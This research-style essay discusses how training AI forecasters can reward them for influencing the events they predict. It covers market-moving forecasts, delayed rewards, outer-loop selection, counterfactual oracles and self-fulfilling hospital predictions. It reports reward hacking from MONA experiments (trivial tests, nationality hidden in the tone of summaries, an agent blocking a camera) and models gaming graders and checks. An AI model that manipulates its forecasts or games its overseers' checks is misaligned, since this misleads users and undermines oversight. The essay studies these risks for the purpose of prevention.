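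Reciprocal scoring rewards a forecaster for predicting the median forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters. If those forecasters are trying to be accurate, the best guess at their median will usually be close to the best guess at the truth. But someone who has good private reasons to believe 60% and expects the group's median to be 30% does best by reporting 30%. The method can't reward knowledge that the group lacks or correct mistakes that everyone shares.

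Developers can also check whether a model's forecasts agree with one another. For instance, its probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to one. Levy notes that models can game such checks. A model would pass this one by assigning 50% to both outcomes.

### Grading the reasoning

Several 2026 systems reward the way a model reaches its forecast. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a model divides its research into stages and summarizes its evidence and current probability after each one. Another language model, which never sees the outcome, grades the searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and summary. Each stage earns a reward between 0 and 1, or −1 if it contains a serious fault such as an invented fact.

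In one study of 150 attempts at live questions, attempts with reasoning errors picked the right outcome about as often as attempts without them. The researchers argue that outcomes are therefore a poor guide to reasoning, but the result could also mean that the errors they looked for don't matter much to accuracy.

Training on the grades improved the forecasts. On 229 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test, the better of two trained models lowered its Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151. On 126 Polymarket questions, its score fell from 0.162 to 0.147, a small gain for so few questions. The market's prices scored better, at 0.134. The result depended on the training set-up. With one grade for the whole attempt instead of one per stage, the same training method lowered the original model's accuracy on the Polymarket questions from 70% to 65%, though another method raised it to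 74%.

UniPat AI also trains its EchoZ model by grading its reasoning, and uses outcomes only to choose the grading criteria. According to Machine Heart, language models propose the criteria and the company refines them separately for each subject. *FutureWorld* objects that rewarding reasoning instead of outcomes leaves a gap between the reward and accurate forecasting. As with the day-seven notifications, criteria that distinguish good forecasters from bad ones may stop doing so once a model is trained to satisfy them.

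A model may also learn to write reasoning that merely looks good. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* notes that a model's stated reasoning can be coherent without supporting its conclusion, and that this is especially hard to detect before the outcome is known. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes a related risk in other tasks. If one model both writes the grading criteria and does the work, training it on the final reward can raise its grades without improving the work. The paper's method instead trains the criteria on verified results.

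### A ten-year question with a one-hour reward

Suppose the institute forecasts whether a commercial fusion power station will be running in ten years' time. A prediction market puts the chance at 0.30, and the institute's model has no reason to disagree. Traders read the institute's forecasts, and within an hour they move the price 40% of the way towards whatever it publishes. The institute rewards the model using cross-entropy, as Levy did, and has to decide whether to use the price from just before publication or from an hour later:

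| Published forecast | Price an hour later | Penalty using the earlier price | Penalty using the later price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

The model does best by publishing 0.30 when it is scored against the earlier price. When it is scored against the later price, it does better by publishing 0.15, although it has no evidence that fusion has become less likely. Cross-entropy is lower when the price is closer to 0 or 1, so the model gains by pushing traders towards certainty. It receives the reward for this influence after an hour, even though the event is ten years away. A model that published one forecast every hour would receive nearly 88,000 rewards before the question resolved.

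The model can earn this reward by influencing traders' beliefs, but not by influencing fusion power itself. A lower price might discourage investors and make a power station less likely, but the model would get no credit for that because it was rewarded years earlier.

Other ways of using the later price remove most of the incentive to move it. If the penalty were the squared gap between the forecast and the later price, the best forecast would again be 0.30, because the model would gain nothing from making the price more extreme. Comparing several attempts with the same later price would also cancel most of the credit for moving it, as it does with outcomes. The problem didn't arise in Levy's own experiments, because the prices were collected in advance and traders couldn't react to the models' forecasts.

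Readers can't affect a reward based on the price before publication or on the median of a panel that never sees the forecast. They also can't affect a grade for reasoning if the grader uses only evidence gathered before publication, although the model could still learn to impress the grader. But a reward based on the earlier price never rewards the model for knowing more than traders do. To reward that knowledge, the institute could keep a forecast private for a year and then compare it with the new price, which would reflect a year of news but no reaction to the forecast. It could still publish any forecasts it didn't use for training.

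## Do long delays keep a predictor from learning to influence outcomes?

If the reward for a forecast took ten years to arrive, a model might seem unlikely to learn that its forecasts can change events, so the delay would act as a safeguard. Training would complete few cycles of forecast, outcome and update. Developers would have replaced the model long before its outcomes came in, so each update would be out of date. Many other events would also have affected the outcome, obscuring the forecast's effect. Developers in a hurry wouldn't train on slow questions at all.

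This argument is mostly implicit, and nobody seems to have set it out in full. Rubi and Johannes come closest to discussing it in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. They consider rewarding an oracle (an AI system that only answers questions) just for what happens within a short time of each answer, in the hope that this would leave no opportunity for manipulation. They aren't optimistic. Questions would have to resolve within that time, which limits what the oracle could predict. If the reward also depended on how unresolved predictions looked when the time ran out, the oracle could gain by changing that outlook immediately.

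Their proposal relies on a short wait, and a long one can make influence easier because it gives readers time to react. The model may also publish more forecasts about the same firm in the meantime. Rubi and Johannes point out that an oracle might aim to look accurate once the outcome is known. Such an oracle would have an incentive to use its later forecasts to make the first one come true.

Long delays slow learning through fewer training cycles, stale updates and confounding events, but they don't remove the reward for influencing outcomes. Bandit learners usually still learn from late outcomes, and delayed retraining settles on the same forecast as immediate retraining. Developers' unwillingness to wait for slow outcomes gives stronger protection, because a model that never trains on those outcomes gets no credit for influencing them. None of the live systems described earlier trains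 on outcomes that take months. But developers could reverse this choice, and remove the protection, as soon as they wanted better long-range forecasts.

### Giving up accuracy now for an easier question later

The most directly relevant experiments are in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which tested whether learners would accept a worse result now to get a better one later. The learners were tiny compared with today's language models, and the researchers built the opportunity for influence into each task.

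In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds 0.25 to the average error now and removes 1 at the next step. A learner that did this every time would have an average error of 1.25.

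Another test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers wanted the agent to defect because they used myopic training, which rewards each action only for its immediate result. Cooperation would mean the agent had learned to pursue a later reward that its training was meant to exclude.

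Ordinary training almost always behaved as intended in both tests. It adjusted each output to improve the current result and ignored the later gain.

The researchers then added an outer loop, a slower process that selects among learners by performance. They used population-based training, in which many learners train side by side. After a set number of steps, called the interval, the outer loop compares the learners' latest results, replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, learners often gave up immediate accuracy or reward for the later gain, even though the training between selections was still myopic.

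This happened more with short intervals, which gave the outer loop more opportunities to select. It also happened more with large populations (the range was 10 to 1,000 learners), because a learner with unusual behaviour was more likely to appear and then spread.

The later gain influenced selection even when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step earlier, so its current reward already includes the benefit. They checked this with an outer loop that added up the rewards over each interval, which produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step.

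The researchers also tried Q-learning without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from past rewards. The agent mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the researchers chose the starting state and gave it an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that preparation, it always learned to defect, so this is weak evidence that myopic training fails without an outer loop.

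To remedy this, the researchers moved every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then went to whichever learner came next, so cooperating gave it little advantage in the outer loop. In the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

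The remedy failed in a simulation of a news site with ten types of users and ten types of articles. A program predicted which article each user would click and displayed its top choice. Seeing an article made that type of user more interested in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The program could therefore become more accurate by changing what users were interested in and which users came back.

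An outer loop selected among 20 such programs for accuracy every ten steps. Accuracy rose faster than with ordinary training, and the mix of users and their interests also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The researchers had designed the simulation so that the audience changed even without the outer loop. Above 60% accuracy, the outer loop caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy, and below 60% it caused less. Moving programs between sites didn't clearly affect how much the audience changed. The researchers think the method doesn't suit this task, because the sites' audiences diverge and the best predictions then differ from site to site.

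### An outer loop that turns once a year

Delay also slows an outer loop, but a few rounds may be enough to select a predictor that influences outcomes. Suppose the institute runs 20 models, each publishing forecasts for its own group of several thousand similar firms. Nineteen publish the accurate forecast of 0.4 and average a Brier score of 0.24. One publishes a false forecast of zero and scores 0.20, because its forecasts keep credit cheap. Once a year, when the outcomes are in, the institute replaces the four worst models with one copy of each of the four best. The number of models publishing zero grows from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 and, after six years, all 20.

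This example leaves out retraining between selections. Supervised retraining would pull the forecasts of zero back towards 0.4, so the result would depend on whether retraining or selection was stronger.

An institute could unintentionally create an outer loop by keeping whichever version of its model had the best track record. Customers could do the same by moving to the forecasting company with the best scores. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists population-based training and economic competition among ways a model could come to influence outcomes even if its ordinary training gave it no credit for doing so.

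### Cutting off later rewards

More recent experiments tested myopic training on language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, used it against reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. Ordinary reinforcement learning also gives each action credit for later rewards. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces those later rewards with someone's judgment:

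reward now + an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later.

The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The researchers proved that controlling later states or rewards benefits an ordinary agent but not an agent trained this way. That agent could still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

The researchers compared the two methods on three tasks. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote code that had to pass them. They told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which its code could pass without solving the problem. MONA led to lower measured rewards but better code, according to a separate set of tests.

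In another task, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made each decision from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always matched the correct decision, while cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality in the tone of the summary. With MONA, it made its decisions without using nationality.

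The last task was a small grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that an agent with a neural network cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none after MONA. Those results relied on perfect approval. When Heath used approval from a trained model instead, the best run still showed no cheating, but the agent did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. Heath's runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals, so the agents may have needed more training.

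The protection disappears if the overseer's approval depends on outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result. The model went back to hiding the nationality in its summaries.

If the institute used myopic training, a forecast published in March would get no credit for making April's firms easier to predict, but it would still get credit for changing its own outcome. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent reward hacking that takes only one step, and a forecast that changes its own outcome seems to be a case of this. The model acts once, and waiting a year for the result doesn't add a step. If the reward is based on the outcome, a forecast of zero still scores better than one of 0.4. To change that, the institute would have to base the reward on something else, such as an expert's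 opinion of the forecast before publication.

A reward can be myopic even if it arrives very late, because myopic training limits which results count towards a forecast's reward, not when those results arrive.

### Learning despite the wait

Many forecasts can be pending at the same time. If an institute makes ten forecasts a day and each takes a year to resolve, it receives no outcomes for the first year and then ten every day. These outcomes aren't independent, since one recession affects all of them, but comparing firms that received different forecasts in the same year largely removes the recession's effect.

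The reply works better for effects that spread. If a year of gloomy forecasts makes every lender more cautious, the whole year counts as one observation, and a decade of forecasts provides only ten. Delay probably protects best against a predictor learning to exploit slow effects on the economy as a whole.

Developers can also avoid the wait by rewarding the model on a surrogate outcome. In the fusion example, the surrogate was a market price, and the model was rewarded within an hour for moving it. The ten-year wait only kept the model from getting credit for influencing the power station itself.

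A model may carry over what it learns on questions that resolve quickly to questions that resolve slowly. Suppose a model makes price forecasts that traders read and that resolve within minutes. If extreme forecasts score better because traders follow them, the model may learn to exaggerate, and then also exaggerate on a ten-year question it has never trained on. No experiment described here tests this directly. The live systems in earlier sections probably didn't learn to exaggerate in this way, because nobody seems to have acted on the forecasts they made in training.

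Hudson's experiments suggest that a predictor that has learned to influence outcomes could be slow to stop. A small model predicted the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision-maker, which usually chose the action with the best predicted result. In training, Hudson gave the model credit for steering the decision-maker towards actions whose results were easy to predict. The model became more accurate about the chosen actions but much less accurate across all eight, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving.

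Hudson then took a model that had learned to steer and removed the credit for steering, much as switching to past questions would. The steering decreased, and it did so faster and further when Hudson trained two differing predictions against each other and rewarded each for how much it outscored the other. As with GRPO's group comparison, making the outcome easier to predict gives neither prediction an advantage.

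A capable model might also infer its influence without seeing any outcomes. Hudson describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of dying is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be accurate, because any forecast above 70% leads to extra care and is much too high, while any forecast of 70% or less leads to no extra care and is at least 20 points too low. A model using the hospital's rule to maximize its expected score would forecast exactly 70%, and 90% of these patients would die.

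Delay can't prevent a model from influencing outcomes if it chooses its answers to maximize their expected score, because it doesn't need to learn from any outcome to do so. But training may not produce such a model. On past questions, reporting an honest probability and maximizing the expected score lead to the same answer, so training can't distinguish between them. The two give different answers only when forecasts influence outcomes.

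For example, suppose that publishing a forecast of 80% would make an event's probability 80%, and publishing a forecast of 30% would make it 30%. An oracle that minimized its expected Brier penalty would choose 80%, for an average penalty of 0.16 instead of 0.21. One that reported its honest probability would not favor either forecast. Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect honest reporting, because minimizing the penalty this way requires extra calculation that brings no benefit during training. They also warn that nobody knows how to make an oracle ignore the consequences of its answers.

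### Scoring only the forecasts nobody read

A more reliable approach is to prevent the forecast from affecting the outcome that determines its reward. Past questions do this automatically. For future events, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the counterfactual oracle. The system hides a small, randomly chosen share of the oracle's answers from everyone, waits for those outcomes and uses only them for training. The reward is

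I × S,

where S is a proper score, and I is 1 if the answer stayed hidden and 0 if people could read it. Answers that people read earn nothing, so the oracle can't gain by influencing its readers. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

The researchers tested the idea on 26 fictional companies, using a small neural network. Profits ranged from 0 to 25 when the forecasts stayed hidden. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts, but its published forecasts remained wrong. Their average squared error should settle at about 19, according to the researchers' formula.

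The institute would face the same problem. Suppose it hides 5% of its forecasts and trains its model only on those. Suppose too that lenders who see no forecast treat a firm as they would after a forecast of zero. One in five of these firms will default, so the model will learn to forecast 0.2. When lenders read that forecast, the true chance rises to 0.3. The model has no incentive to manipulate lenders, but its published forecasts are ten percentage points too low. The institute could correct them before publication if it knew β.

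Hiding forecasts also reduces the training data, from 3,650 outcomes a year to about 180. Rubi and Johannes note that this kind of training can be expensive and slow. Hiding forecasts doesn't shorten the delay, but it works as a protection however long the delay is, because a hidden forecast can't influence people.

Keeping the answer hidden gets harder as the wait gets longer. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against hiding one oracle's answer and then asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might expect this and predict a world in which people read the second answer. An institute that released a new model every month could make this mistake about a dozen times before a one-year forecast resolved.

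Other organisations could cause the same problem. Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies asking their own counterfactual oracles about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own answer but accounts for the effect of the other's, and the two may converge on a self-fulfilling forecast.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variation in which the oracle's answers go unread only in the imagined world it uses for planning, so nobody has to hide its real answers. The oracle's usefulness would then depend on how well that imagined world represented a real world in which nobody reads the answers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a causal diagram to show why the original design works. The real world doesn't affect the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world.

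*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader rule. Under this rule, developers train a predictor on a fixed dataset and never use the results of deploying it to update it or to choose between saved versions, though they may add those results to the dataset for a later training run. The predictor can still forecast how people would react to its answers, but it gets no reward for causing one reaction over another.

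The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most

C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized predictors with a similar training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, because causing serious harm would require many coordinated errors and training wouldn't reward those errors. They haven't measured either number, and their paper describes requirements for a system rather than a finished system.

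The rule would also be hard to follow. The institute could keep adding recorded defaults to its data, but it could never treat a model's good scores on published forecasts as a reason to keep it. If the institute did follow the rule, training would no longer reward influence, but published forecasts would still affect defaults and could do harm.

### Finding the harm too late

Long delays also make harmful forecasts harder to notice. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) studied hospitals that give a treatment only to patients with a good predicted outcome, perhaps because the treatment is scarce or hard on the patient. If the treatment would have helped the other patients, withholding it makes their outcomes worse, and those poor outcomes match the model's predictions.

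Suppose a hospital has two equal-sized groups of patients and treats everyone. In the first group 70% survive a year, and in the second 50% do. A model learns these rates exactly, and the hospital then treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 60%. Without treatment, survival in the second group falls from 50% to 30%.

A common way to evaluate such a model is to measure how often it gives a survivor a better forecast than a patient who died, counting ties as half. In this example, that figure rises from 60% to 70% after the hospital starts using the model, even though 20 more of every 100 patients in the weaker group now die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the setting they study, this measure never gets worse when the treatment helps everyone.

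The hospital could detect that something had changed by comparing predicted survival (50%) with actual survival (30%), but it would have to wait for the outcomes. If the weaker group had 100 new patients a month, about 1,200 would have gone without treatment by the time the first ones reached the one-year mark. About 240 of them would die within a year of their prediction but would have survived that year with treatment. If the same difference showed up after one month, the hospital could discover it after about 100 patients and 20 avoidable deaths. It could also notice sooner by tracking deaths as they happened and comparing them with the number expected if everyone received treatment.

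The hospital might also mistake the gap for ordinary forecasting error. If it retrained the model on the new outcomes, the model's predicted survival rate for the weaker group would fall to 30%. The forecasts would then match the outcomes, and the hospital would keep withholding a treatment that worked.
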